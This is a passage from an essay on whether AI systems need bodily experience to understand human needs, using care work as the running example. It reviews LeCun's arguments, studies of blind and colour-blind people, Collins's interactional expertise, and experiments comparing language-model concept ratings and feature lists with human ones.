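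A more basic objection is that bodily needs may explain why someone helps without being necessary for knowing what help another person needs. In an experiment by Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man, which Kadambi and colleagues cite, each simulated agent earned rewards for keeping its own internal state in balance. The agents helped each other only when their states were coupled, so that one agent's distress also disturbed the other. Agents that could only observe a partner's state had the information but didn't help. They lacked a motive, which can also come from other sources, such as the human feedback that companies use to train language models.

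LeCun proposes a system that separates knowledge from motive. One module predicts what will happen next, and another computes "discomfort". This is only a design, so it doesn't prove that the separation works.

Human carers are a partial test of whether understanding someone's needs requires having had the same experiences. A care assistant who has never had a stroke can tell when a resident who has had one is in pain or wants to be left alone. But she has felt pain and embarrassment in other circumstances and can draw on those experiences. Every human carer has bodily needs, so human cases can't show whether a system with none could manage with descriptions alone.

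### A four-year-old's terabytes

LeCun's best-known argument against relying on text compares the amount of text used to train AI with the amount of visual data a young child takes in. A clip of him explaining it circulated on X in November 2026, and *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews, gives the figures. Large language models train on some 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available online. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. The optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second, so the child's brain has received about 115 terabytes through the eyes. LeCun rounds both totals to about 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

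LeCun's multiplication is right, but the numbers that go into it are uncertain. In March 2024, he put the text at 20 terabytes and the child's vision at about 1,000, a ratio of 50 to 1 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). In his slides from September 2025, the ratio is about 1.3 to 1. His estimate of the text had grown to 90 terabytes, but most of the change came from his estimate of what the optic nerves carry, which fell from 20 megabytes a second to two. The ratio fell by a factor of about 40, but his conclusion stayed the same. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still making the comparison on stage in Paris in July 2026. If the world's text grew by another third, the language model would have more data than the child, but nobody would expect that to make it able to load a dishwasher.

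A byte of vision and a byte of text also differ in how much new information they carry. For most of a child's day, each moment looks almost exactly like the one before, so most of the visual bytes repeat what the brain already has. Lex Fridman raised a version of this objection with LeCun in the 2024 interview, suggesting that language is already highly compressed and might contain enough to build a model of the world. LeCun answered that language only approximates what people perceive and imagine, and that most of our knowledge comes from interacting with the physical world. He may well be right, but his answer is about what text leaves out, and the byte count adds little to it.

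LeCun's own research makes the count even harder to use. He wants systems to discard most visual detail, such as the texture of a carpet, because nobody can predict it. If much of the 115 terabytes should be discarded, the total can't measure what the child has learned. In LeCun's favor, repetition can help a learner. A child who sees hundreds of cups fall, each from a slightly different angle, can work out what the falls have in common.

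Children born blind get none of this visual stream, yet they still learn to talk and to reason about everyday life. They do have hearing, touch and movement, which the calculation leaves out. Leaving out touch is a serious omission for care work, because video doesn't directly record the resistance a carer feels when moving a stiff arm, even though that information might amount to only a few bytes a second.

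The leading systems also learn from video. GPT-6 Astra's training drew on more than a million hours of footage, over sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, even if some of that footage reached the model only as text. According to LeCun's slides, people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every half hour. Video is plentiful, so the difficulty must be in learning from it.

Babies pick up language much faster and more efficiently than language models do, according to *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). One explanation is that babies take in so much besides words. Another is that they have a better way of learning, in which case more data of any kind wouldn't close the gap.

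### World models without bodies

LeCun wants to build a *world model*, which he describes in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) as a model that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. A system with such a model can predict the results of different actions before acting and choose the ones that lead to its goal. The care assistant does something similar when she puts the brake on the wheelchair because she foresees it rolling away.

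LeCun spent about ten years training networks to predict the pixels of the next frames in a video, and he says this approach essentially failed. He explained the problem to Gamble with a pen balanced on a hand. When you let go, you know the pen will fall, but not in which direction, and a network that predicts every pixel has to predict the direction too. His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One part, the encoder, turns the video into an abstract summary, and another part predicts the summary of what comes next. The encoder can leave out unpredictable details, but engineers have to stop it from leaving out everything, because a summary that never changes is very easy to predict.

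None of this requires a body. Brown University (2026) reports on a lecture in which LeCun named images, video, audio and scientific data as the inputs a world model must handle. In the 2024 interview, he said that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that it could be a simulated one. Gamble argues that knowledge of how objects fall and liquids behave holds true whichever body is acting. The DoNews summary says LeCun called for embodied perception, but in the remarks it quotes, he calls only for systems that understand the real world. He therefore firmly opposes relying on text but seems to accept the main claim of the sufficiency view. He also has a commercial interest, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build world models.

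Whether a system can learn such a model by watching depends on what it has to predict. LeCun points out in his conversation with Manyika that astronomers predict planetary motion very well even though they can't move the planets. Babies, however, experiment. Eight-month-olds in highchairs throw one toy after another on the floor and watch it fall, and a helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't. Dressing a resident is more like these experiments than like astronomy. A system can learn something from films of other people's attempts, but the films don't show how hard they pulled. Some consequences also depend on whose body is acting, since the assistant can reach the cup and the resident can't.

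LeCun went too far when he told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. An agent that repairs a program has to anticipate what its changes will do, and LeCun accepts that language models work well for coding and mathematics, where he thinks manipulating symbols is most of the reasoning. He also predicts that they will never manage everyday tasks that take a little common sense and planning. Testers can check this prediction by giving them such tasks.

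### Experience of one's own

David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, object instead to current training's reliance on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that systems that learn from such data can't get far beyond what humans already know, and that high-quality human data is running out. They suggest that a model trained on the thinking of a thousand years ago would have explained physical events in religious terms, and that only contact with the world could have corrected it. They want agents that act over months or years and learn from the results.

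LeCun objects to relying on text, while Silver and Sutton object to relying on other people's experience. Training on a vast library of films would partly meet LeCun's objection but not Silver and Sutton's, because the films show other people's actions. One of Silver and Sutton's main examples, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, has practically no sensory input. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated around a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Kadambi and colleagues cite the game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero, for which self-play worked better than learning from human data. They add that nobody has yet scaled this approach up to robots in the real world.

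Silver and Sutton's account of rewards is the part of their argument that matters most for everyday work. An expert often rates an agent's proposal before anyone has tried it, for instance by reading a cake recipe. Silver and Sutton would rather have someone bake the cake and report how it tastes. Similarly, a system that plans the resident's afternoon could learn from how tired she says she is at four o'clock, instead of from a manager who thinks the plan looks sensible. The system wouldn't need a body for this, but someone would have to carry out the plan and ask her. Unlike a chess program, which can lose a million games without hurting anyone, the system could test only one plan each afternoon, and the resident would have to live through the bad ones.

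## Evidence from people who lack a particular experience

Everyone lacks some kinds of experience. Some people have never been able to see, others cannot tell red from green, and most have never worked in a physics laboratory. If even one person without an experience clearly understands what others say and do about it, then that experience is not necessary for that understanding.

Researchers have to check such cases carefully, because a person who lacks one sense may have learned through another. A woman blind from birth knows the shape of a cup because she has held one. Failures are ambiguous too. If she doesn't know the color of a hippo, that may be because this knowledge requires sight or because nobody ever mentioned it to her. Color is especially useful for this research because nobody can hear or touch it, so blind people have to learn about it mainly from language.

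### What people blind from birth know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke thought a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow but might take "yellow" for the name of a texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 adults blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults, of 20 and 35. In the main task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by color. The researchers calculated how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile and correlated the blind group's results with the sighted group's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the groups ranked the pairs identically, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated.

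The correlation was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for color. When sorting by color, sighted people consistently put polar bears with sheep and swans, and pigs with flamingos. The blind group's color piles showed no such pattern.

Kim and colleagues conclude from this result that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can work out that they have wings and feathers, but not the color of their breasts. If blind people instead learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, color should have been the easiest property to learn, because sighted participants could label their color piles in a word or two, while their labels for the shape piles were long and vague.

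The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 63 percent of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while 65 percent of sighted participants chose the parrot. Inference sometimes worked better than sight. Most blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish, while most sighted participants said they have skin. Shark scales are too fine to see easily.

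Blind participants were less consistent about finer distinctions. Both blind and sighted participants ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only sighted participants consistently ranked bears above cows. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports a similar pattern. Blind participants listed fewer perceptual features of animals than sighted participants did. When they had to convey words by silent gestures, they gestured less often than sighted participants for animals and for objects too big to handle, but equally often for objects that people can handle.

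Some of these differences may not be gaps in understanding. According to *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, sighted people in industrialized societies rely heavily on appearance to judge how similar two animals are, while experts rely more on behavior and habitat. A blind person who disagrees with the average sighted person about how similar crows and doves are could be closer to the expert's view.

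Kim and colleagues could not fully rule out another explanation, which also goes back to Locke. Blind people can connect descriptions of shape to round and pointed things they have felt, but they have no such experience to connect to "white". Harnad's account of grounding would predict the same result.

In 2021, however, Judy Kim and colleagues found that blind people understand a good deal about color. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes their experiments with 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. Participants named the colors of common objects, judged how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same color, and explained why things have the colors they do. Both groups thought that two lemons would probably match and that two cars might well not. They also expected two stop signs to match, because a stop sign's color is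 part of how it works. Participants could have remembered some of these facts, but the two groups also gave very similar answers about invented objects, which nobody could have heard of.

Blind participants did worse on the simple facts. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites this research's finding that half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, compared with all of the sighted ones. Marina Bedny, who led the research, said in a National Eye Institute release (2021) that people tend to assume nearly the reverse, that someone blind from birth could learn that tomatoes are red but would miss any deeper understanding of color.

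Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colors various objects were likely to have. Both groups expected more colors in a fairy tale book than in an instruction manual, and more in fruit candies than in painkillers. On average, a blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for a sighted participant. Estimates from a text-only version of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, also correlated with people's, though less strongly.

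A sighted participant explained their estimate for fairy tale books by saying that the ones at home were colorful, while a blind participant said that colors grab a child's attention. GPT-4 justified its answer about instruction manuals with "Most I've seen usually have a base color", although it had never seen one. A model's own explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it learned something.

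The practical gap left by lacking an experience is smaller than one might expect, and it is a gap in information rather than understanding. *Consensus Paper* gives the example of a blind person trying to match a shirt to a pair of trousers. Similarly, a care assistant who was blind from birth could understand perfectly well why a resident wears the lilac cardigan when her daughter visits, but she couldn't find it among three cardigans of the same wool unless a colleague told her which one it was or sewed in a label.

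### Fluent in a trade without practising it

People often have to understand jobs they have never done. The sociologist Harry Collins calls the relevant ability *interactional expertise*, which is fluency in the language of a trade without the ability to practise it. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004), he argued that someone could learn to say everything that can be said about riding a bicycle just by spending enough time with cyclists.

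He did not mean that this person could ride. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, say that conversation can't teach anyone a practice, but it can teach an understanding of the practice. They think this understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgments. They believe that managers of technical projects depend on it, as do sports coaches who never played. The strongest version of their claim, the *strong interactional hypothesis*, is that in principle no test that uses only language could distinguish someone with this understanding from a practitioner.

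Collins, Evans and colleagues use imitation games to test whether people can learn to understand an experience they lack through talk alone. A judge who belongs to a group questions two hidden people, a member and someone pretending to be one, and tries to tell which is which. In the first of these experiments, color-blind people pretended to have normal color vision. Color-blind people grow up constantly hearing others talk about color, so they should do well if talk is enough. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) reports that judges could not distinguish people who were well socialized in a group's language from full members, but could pick out people who lacked that socialization. In a separate study, *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, people with and without color blindness linked colors to emotions in very similar ways, whether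 they saw patches of color or only the words for them.

Collins and Evans then tested people who had been blind from a very early age. They did not really believe their own hypothesis and hoped to find where it failed, but blind people passed as sighted well enough to surprise them. Sighted people did much worse at passing as blind. Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, explains the difference by exposure, since blind people live among sighted people's talk, while few sighted people spend much time listening to blind people. The sighted people's poor results show that the game can be lost, and suggest that imagination and general knowledge are no substitute for years of listening.

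### The sociologist among the physicists

Collins also tested himself. From the mid-1990s he spent about a decade among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. He went to nearly all their conferences and talked physics with them over lunch and dinner. He couldn't do their calculations or help build their equipment. One gravitational-wave physicist then set seven technical questions, and Collins and a second physicist from the field each answered them. Nine more physicists in the field read the two sets of answers. Seven said they couldn't tell who was who, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

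The rules of the test helped Collins. He and Evans acknowledge that the questions could not involve mathematics or personal history, and that someone edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. Without mathematics, the test left out much of what physicists do. The experiment was also very small, with nine judges and one pair of answers.

Collins ran a more informative version in 2015, when he thought his knowledge had faded. He answered eight new questions, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Four other gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers out of 32 points. The specialists averaged 27 points and Collins got 25, while the astronomers averaged 19 and the social scientists 17. Years of conversation with specialists apparently prepared Collins for these questions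 much better than a physics career in the same department prepared the astronomers.

The scores depend heavily on who marks the answers. Two social scientists with no knowledge of the field gave all four groups between 17 and 20 points, and put Collins slightly ahead of the real specialists. Outsiders have trouble telling apart people who all sound like experts. The same problem affects anyone who judges an AI system's advice about a trade they don't know.

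One of Collins's mistakes shows how this kind of expertise goes out of date. When asked why a future detector should go underground, he answered that changes in air density would pull on its mirrors. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground were the more serious problem. Collins had missed the change because he no longer spent much time with the physicists.

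An argument Collins had in 2000 is better evidence of his understanding than either test. Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, told him that a small prototype had already shown that the noise could be kept low enough, so the team only had to build a longer version. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique the full-size detector would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that adding it could create new sources of noise, though he considered them a routine engineering matter. Collins was drawing on the views of a dissenting physicist, but he still had to recognize which question to ask next.

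### Dreyfus, Selinger and Madeleine

The idea of interactional expertise grew out of a dispute about AI. Dreyfus held that computers need bodies to be intelligent. The AI researcher Doug Lenat disagreed, citing the case of Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat*. Madeleine had been almost totally disabled from birth, but according to Sacks she spoke fluently. She had learned from conversation about many activities she could never have taken part in.

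Dreyfus and another philosopher, Evan Selinger, replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back, and could build her understanding of the world on that. Collins was more impressed by how little body she had needed. He argued that even if some minimal body is necessary, people can learn the rest by talking. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, countered that he misunderstood embodiment. They objected, among other things, that he treated the body as a collection of separate parts, most of which a person could lose while keeping the rest. In *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (2007), a later exchange among Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, Selinger granted that Collins's evidence about learning through language was valuable.

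Collins tried to settle the matter by separating two claims. He accepts that a community's language depends on its members' bodies, but not that each speaker needs a body like the others'. Lions, he points out, would have no word for chairs as we know them, because their knees don't bend like ours. But he thinks a lion cub that could converse and grew up among people would learn to talk about chairs as we do, although it could never sit on one comfortably.

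This distinction helps us think about language models, whose training text comes from people with ordinary bodies. But the lion cub is imaginary, and Madeleine is weak evidence for such a large claim. Collins and Evans concede that Sacks's account isn't a reliable source on this point, because he was writing for a different purpose. They also say that the strong interactional hypothesis needs some modification, because certain conditions present from birth affect brain development.

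A more serious limit of all this evidence is that every person in these studies had a body, other working senses and years of life among people. Collins had never built a detector, but he had handled tools, waited for late colleagues and eaten many lunches with physicists. These cases show that people can manage without a particular kind of experience when they have the others, but they can't show what someone would understand without any of them.

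A text-only model is in that position, so its performance is more direct evidence on the question than any blind person's. But it was trained on far more language than anyone could hear in a lifetime, so GPT-4 and a blind adult may reach similar answers about fairy tale books in different ways. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that the blind adult reasons from what the maker wanted, and they leave open whether the model does the same or draws on its training text.

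### Collins on language models

Collins sided with Lenat about bodies but agreed with Dreyfus that the computers of the time could not be intelligent. Collins's reason was that nobody could socialize them. Language models have since impressed him more. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) describes startling improvements in how they handle language and says they could keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet. He complains that they have no moral compass, because they produce fabrications as fluently as facts.

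Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, compare how scientists and language models come by their knowledge. One example is a 1996 paper by the physicist Joe Weber that claimed to link gravitational waves with bursts of gamma rays. When Collins asked gravitational-wave physicists about it, he found that he was the only person who had read it. Weber had lost so much credibility that the others had ignored the paper. It looked respectable on the page, and nearly twenty years later it still passed the automatic screening of a major physics archive.

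A current model could easily have been trained on accounts of this paper, because Collins has described the episode in print several times. It would have more trouble with a paper from last month that physicists had dismissed only in conversation. Access to that conversation would help the model much more than having a body. The obstacle is therefore a lack of social and local context. *More problems of large language models* (2026), a follow-up paper, also traces these systems' failures mainly to their sources of information.

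Giving a model the group's private messages would only partly solve the problem. Collins was on the physicists' mailing lists in September 2015, when the detectors picked up their first gravitational wave. He saved 104 emails from the first two days, written by 45 people. He knew only about 20 of them, and he often couldn't tell how seriously to take what the others wrote. He understood the physics well enough, but he didn't know who tended to be overconfident or whose odd ideas people usually ignored. A system that reads a care home's handover notes could have the same difficulty with "very unsettled again", which might be alarming from one nurse and routine from another.

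## Comparisons of model concepts with human concepts

Researchers can also test language models directly, by giving them many of the same tasks as people and comparing the answers.

In a *rating task*, the researcher chooses the dimensions in advance. For the word "flower", for example, people rate how exciting or calming it is, how easy it is to picture, and how much they experience it by smelling or through movements of the torso. These ratings form a row of numbers, presumably high for smell and low for the torso. Researchers average the ratings from many people to get a human norm, and a model can rate the word on the same dimensions.

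In a *listing task*, people see only the word and write down whatever comes to mind. For "sympathy", someone might write "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". A coder then sorts these properties into categories. "Hug" is sensorimotor because people can feel a hug, "friends" is social, and "joy" is an internal state. "Sun" is only a verbal association because it has some link with sympathy but doesn't describe it. If ten people list four properties each, the profile of "sympathy" is the share of those forty properties in each category.

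A rating shows what someone can say about a flower's smell when asked. A list shows whether the smell comes up at all.

### Ratings of the senses and movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings came from two published sets, one from 829 people and one from 3,500. When asked how strongly they experienced a word through their senses or movements, the models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers instead asked how strongly human beings experience it.

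They then checked, for each model and dimension, whether the model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with each other. Seven dimensions, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, were not directly about the senses or movement. On these, the models matched people in 16 of 28 comparisons. They matched people in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the six senses, which included sensations inside the body, and in 2 of 20 for movements of five parts of the body. GPT-4 accounted for all six of these sensory and movement matches.

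A "match" here means only that the researchers found no evidence of a shortfall. They had far fewer pairs of people to compare for the senses and movement than for the other dimensions, which makes a shortfall harder to detect there, so the decline is probably real.

Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why movement had the worst results. People may rarely describe movements in writing, or concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. The first reason fits Moravec's account of skills that people use without effort, and if it is right, the problem would be missing data.

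The researchers collected the GPT ratings in May and June 2023, so these models are several generations old. They found that GPT-4 and Gemini, which had trained on images, improved on the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM most clearly on dimensions related to vision. But GPT-4 and Gemini are also newer than the models they were compared with, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of the images. GPT-4 nearly matched people on taste, where GPT-3.5 had been far behind, and images are unlikely to explain that improvement. Matched pairs of models give a cleaner test of what images add.

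*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports a similar shortfall for several GPT models. The larger models came closer to human ratings of how strongly concepts are experienced through each sense, but every model's ratings differed from people's more than people's ratings differed from each other.

### What models list unprompted

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave the listing task to 21 newer models, using 293 abstract nouns. For each category, they correlated each model's shares with people's across all the nouns, then averaged the correlations. The best model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.38. Two separate groups of people would reach about 0.97.

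Larger models were not reliably closer to people. For example, the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.27, and the largest scored 0.20. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

Feelings and other internal states made up 32.5 percent of the properties people listed, compared with 13.5 percent of GPT-5.4's and less than 8 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Verbal associations made up nearly half of the models' lists and about a quarter of people's. The models listed roughly as many sensorimotor properties as people did, though often for different words. The largest difference in content was therefore in feelings rather than the senses. This fits Kadambi and colleagues' concern about internal states better than it fits the idea that models mainly lack cameras and hands.

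The gap remained after several changes to the task. Asking for up to twelve properties instead of four didn't close it. Asking the models to write what an ordinary person would think of brought the answers of two of the three leading models slightly closer to people's. Asking them to recall moments when they had personally encountered the thing made all three models' answers less like people's.

Some of the gap could come from the method. The original participants received German words, while the models worked from English translations, but a second experiment with English instructions gave almost the same result, with a best score of 0.37 against 0.92 for people. The categories are also fuzzy, and two of the researchers agreed on only 69 percent of the properties they both sorted. When different people sort the properties, the human figure of 0.97 may therefore be somewhat higher than any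 model could reach, though this is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Chlapanis and colleagues argue that the problem is specific to abstract concepts, because models did better on concrete words in the second experiment. Even on concrete words, the best model reached only 0.53, against 0.92 for people.

Part of the gap seems to come from the tuning that companies do after a model has learned to predict text. The researchers compared two small models with their untuned versions. For Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, the untuned version scored 0.45 and the tuned one 0.36. For the smallest Gemma 3, the scores were 0.41 and 0.37. Both untuned versions also listed more feelings. Neither version of each model has a body, so lacking one can't explain this part of the gap. The comparison is rough because untuned models need several worked examples to follow the instructions, and those examples influence what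 they list.

### Knowing something when asked

The same 21 models did much better at rating than at listing. Chlapanis and colleagues had them rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including color, touch, emotion and motion. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.76, compared with about 0.87 for people. The gap between rating and listing remained when the researchers used the same 93 words for both tasks. On average, models reached 78 percent of the human figure when rating and 32 percent when listing.

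| Model | Listing | Rating, all dimensions | Rating, senses | Rating, motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Sensory ratings improved with model size. The smallest Gemma 3 model scored slightly below zero on them, and the largest scored 0.70. The leading models now score between 0.8 and 0.9, which suggests that most of the sensory shortfall of 2023 has gone, at least for ratings. Ratings of motion are still weak, and larger models are not consistently better at them.

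The difference between listing and rating matters at work. If the care home manager asks a model whether a wool cardigan could irritate a resident's dry skin, it will probably answer yes. But the manager might only ask it to choose clothes for the daughter's visit, without mentioning skin. A care assistant who has worn an itchy sweater may think of the irritation anyway. If the model needs a prompt, the manager has to know what to ask, and so must already know much of what the model was supposed to contribute.

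People who hold the sufficiency view can argue that the ratings show models already have the knowledge, and that better training or prompts might get them to use it. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) provides some support for this. It found that telling text-only models to "see" or "hear" made their internal states more similar to those of networks trained on images or sound.

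People who think embodied experience is necessary can answer that the important part is using the knowledge without being asked. According to the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's theory of human concepts, understanding a word involves partly re-creating the experiences behind it. Someone who hears "sympathy" may faintly relive being hugged. A model could rate "sympathy" correctly from what people have written about hugs, without re-creating any such experience.

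The sufficiency view explains the sensory results well, since small models had little of this knowledge and large models had most of it. It explains the motion results less well, because models do poorly at rating motion even when asked about it directly. A better prompt may therefore not fix the problem.

### Looking inside the model

Chlapanis and colleagues also looked for this knowledge in the internal activity of two small Gemma 3 models. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that separates a model's activity into many features, ideally with one recognizable subject each. Gemini wrote riddle-like sentences that each ended in a particular noun. For example, one described friends who jump out of the dark on your birthday and ended in "surprise". The researchers removed the last word and recorded which features were active just before the model would have produced it.

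They then checked whether these features were more active for words that people had rated highly on a given dimension. For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of between 0.6 and 0.8 with human ratings. It sometimes matched those ratings better than the model's own stated ratings did. When the researchers increased the activity of a feature for social content, the model listed more social properties. Increasing the features for the senses, motion and emotion had similar effects.

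This suggests that a model can have information about the senses that doesn't appear in its answers. But the researchers chose the best match from many candidate features, so the correlations look stronger than a typical feature's would be. The features also don't fit their labels neatly. One that tracked motion responded to forceful or momentous events in general, and one that tracked time seemed to be about advantages and setbacks. The researchers treat this part of their work as exploratory.

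### How much of the senses is in text

Other experiments show that even older models learned a lot about perception from text. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou and Kulmizev, 2021) compared how language models represent color words with a standard map of how similar colors look to people. The two corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colors than cool ones.

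In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colors, pitches, tastes and other stimuli. The best correlations with human judgments were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and 0.89 for color. They were lower for spoken consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and the sounds of musical instruments (0.42). For pitch and consonants, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The researchers had collected those two sets of human judgments themselves, so the models couldn't have memorized them.

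The models' answers also had a human-like structure. When the researchers arranged the colors so that those the models judged similar were close together, the colors formed a color wheel. Pitches formed a spiral, because the models, like Western listeners, judged notes an octave apart to be especially similar. GPT-4 named colors differently in Russian, which has separate everyday words for light and dark blue.

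The color result is not very surprising, because the models received each color as a code giving its amounts of red, green and blue. They could have found similar colors partly by simple arithmetic. The six kinds of stimuli didn't include touch or effort, and effort matters more than color when someone is moving a stiff arm. Marjieh and colleagues also found that training on images had given GPT-4 no special advantage on color. It had improved about as much on pitch, which suggests that the improvement came from better training on text.

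In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 70B, a model trained only to predict text. They gave it descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it supply the word. With 24 worked examples, it gave the right word 89 percent of the time. They then treated the model's internal state at that point as its concept of the thing described.

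These internal states predicted how people rated things within a category, such as how fast different animals are. Across 52 combinations of a category and a feature, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. The model did less well at choosing the odd one out of three objects. It agreed with people 52 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing and a maximum of about 68 percent, because people differ in their choices. It had the most trouble when people had relied on color or texture. The blind participants' card sorting also differed most from sighted people's on color.

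Du and colleagues had used the same kind of odd-one-out task on a larger scale, with 4.7 million judgments about 1,854 objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that both a text-based GPT-3.5 and an early Gemini model with vision sorted objects along dimensions that people could easily interpret, such as whether something was an animal or had a fine pattern. These dimensions aligned strongly with those behind human judgments.

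Xu, Zhang and colleagues caution that a model doesn't necessarily draw on these internal concepts when it writes ordinary text, which is consistent with the listing results. The researchers used a task designed to bring out the concepts, and a rating question does much the same.

### Maps made from the company words keep

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) seemed to show that models also learn the layout of the world from text. Gurnee and Tegmark fed the names of almost 40,000 places into Meta's Llama 2 models and recorded the models' internal activity. They then fitted a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts latitude and longitude from that activity, and tested it on places that weren't used to fit it. With the largest model, the probe accounted for 91 percent of the variation in position. Another probe predicted the years in which historical figures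 died. Gurnee and Tegmark called such representations basic ingredients of a world model.

They also considered that the map might come from the probe rather than the model. If the model represented only which country each place is in, the probe could learn where the countries are and put every place near the middle of its country, which would look like a good map of the world.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this explanation with much simpler word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that summarize which other words a word tends to appear with. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name accounted for about half of the variation in position. For example, the vectors for eastern places' names were closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt", and the vectors for western places' names were closer to those for the names of American universities.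 Vectors built for each place from its use in Wikipedia accounted for 79 percent.

A small Llama 2 model still did better, at about 90 percent. Half of its predictions were within 760 kilometers of the right spot, compared with about 2,450 for the Wikipedia vectors. But most of its advantage came from putting places in the right country, and it was poor at ordering places within a country. Barenholtz argues that a successful probe can't show whether a model has a map or only associations between words. He doesn't conclude that language models lack maps.

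The same problem affects claims about feelings. Other researchers had found that models' internal activity distinguishes descriptions of pain from similar sentences about fear, sadness or ordinary events. Barenholtz got much of the same result with fixed word vectors, which scored a sentence about pain higher than one from the comparison set at least 85 percent of the time. Nobody would claim that fixed word vectors feel pain, so making this distinction doesn't show that a model does.

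These results support the sufficiency view in one way, because they show that even a very crude summary of text contains a lot of information about the world. They also make it harder to argue from a model's internal states that it understands a place or a feeling as a person does.

### Training a model on human ratings

If a model already has some information about the senses and movement, a little training might bring it out. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini extra training on 2,358 words that people had rated for six senses and for movements of five parts of the body. They then tested whether words that people rated similarly were also rated similarly by the model, using 1,572 other words. The correlation between the human and model patterns of similarity rose from 0.19 to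 0.72.

Some of what the model learned carried over to other ratings. Training on Dutch words raised the English score to 0.58. Agreement on movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35, even though the Dutch data covered only the senses.

It's less clear what the model learned. Before the extra training, its ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight correlated slightly negatively with human ratings. The model was probably using the scale differently from people, since a lack of information about what people can see is very unlikely to explain so poor a match. The training may mainly have corrected this. A version trained on multiple-choice questions about the senses barely improved at rating, which also suggests that much of the gain was specific to the rating task.

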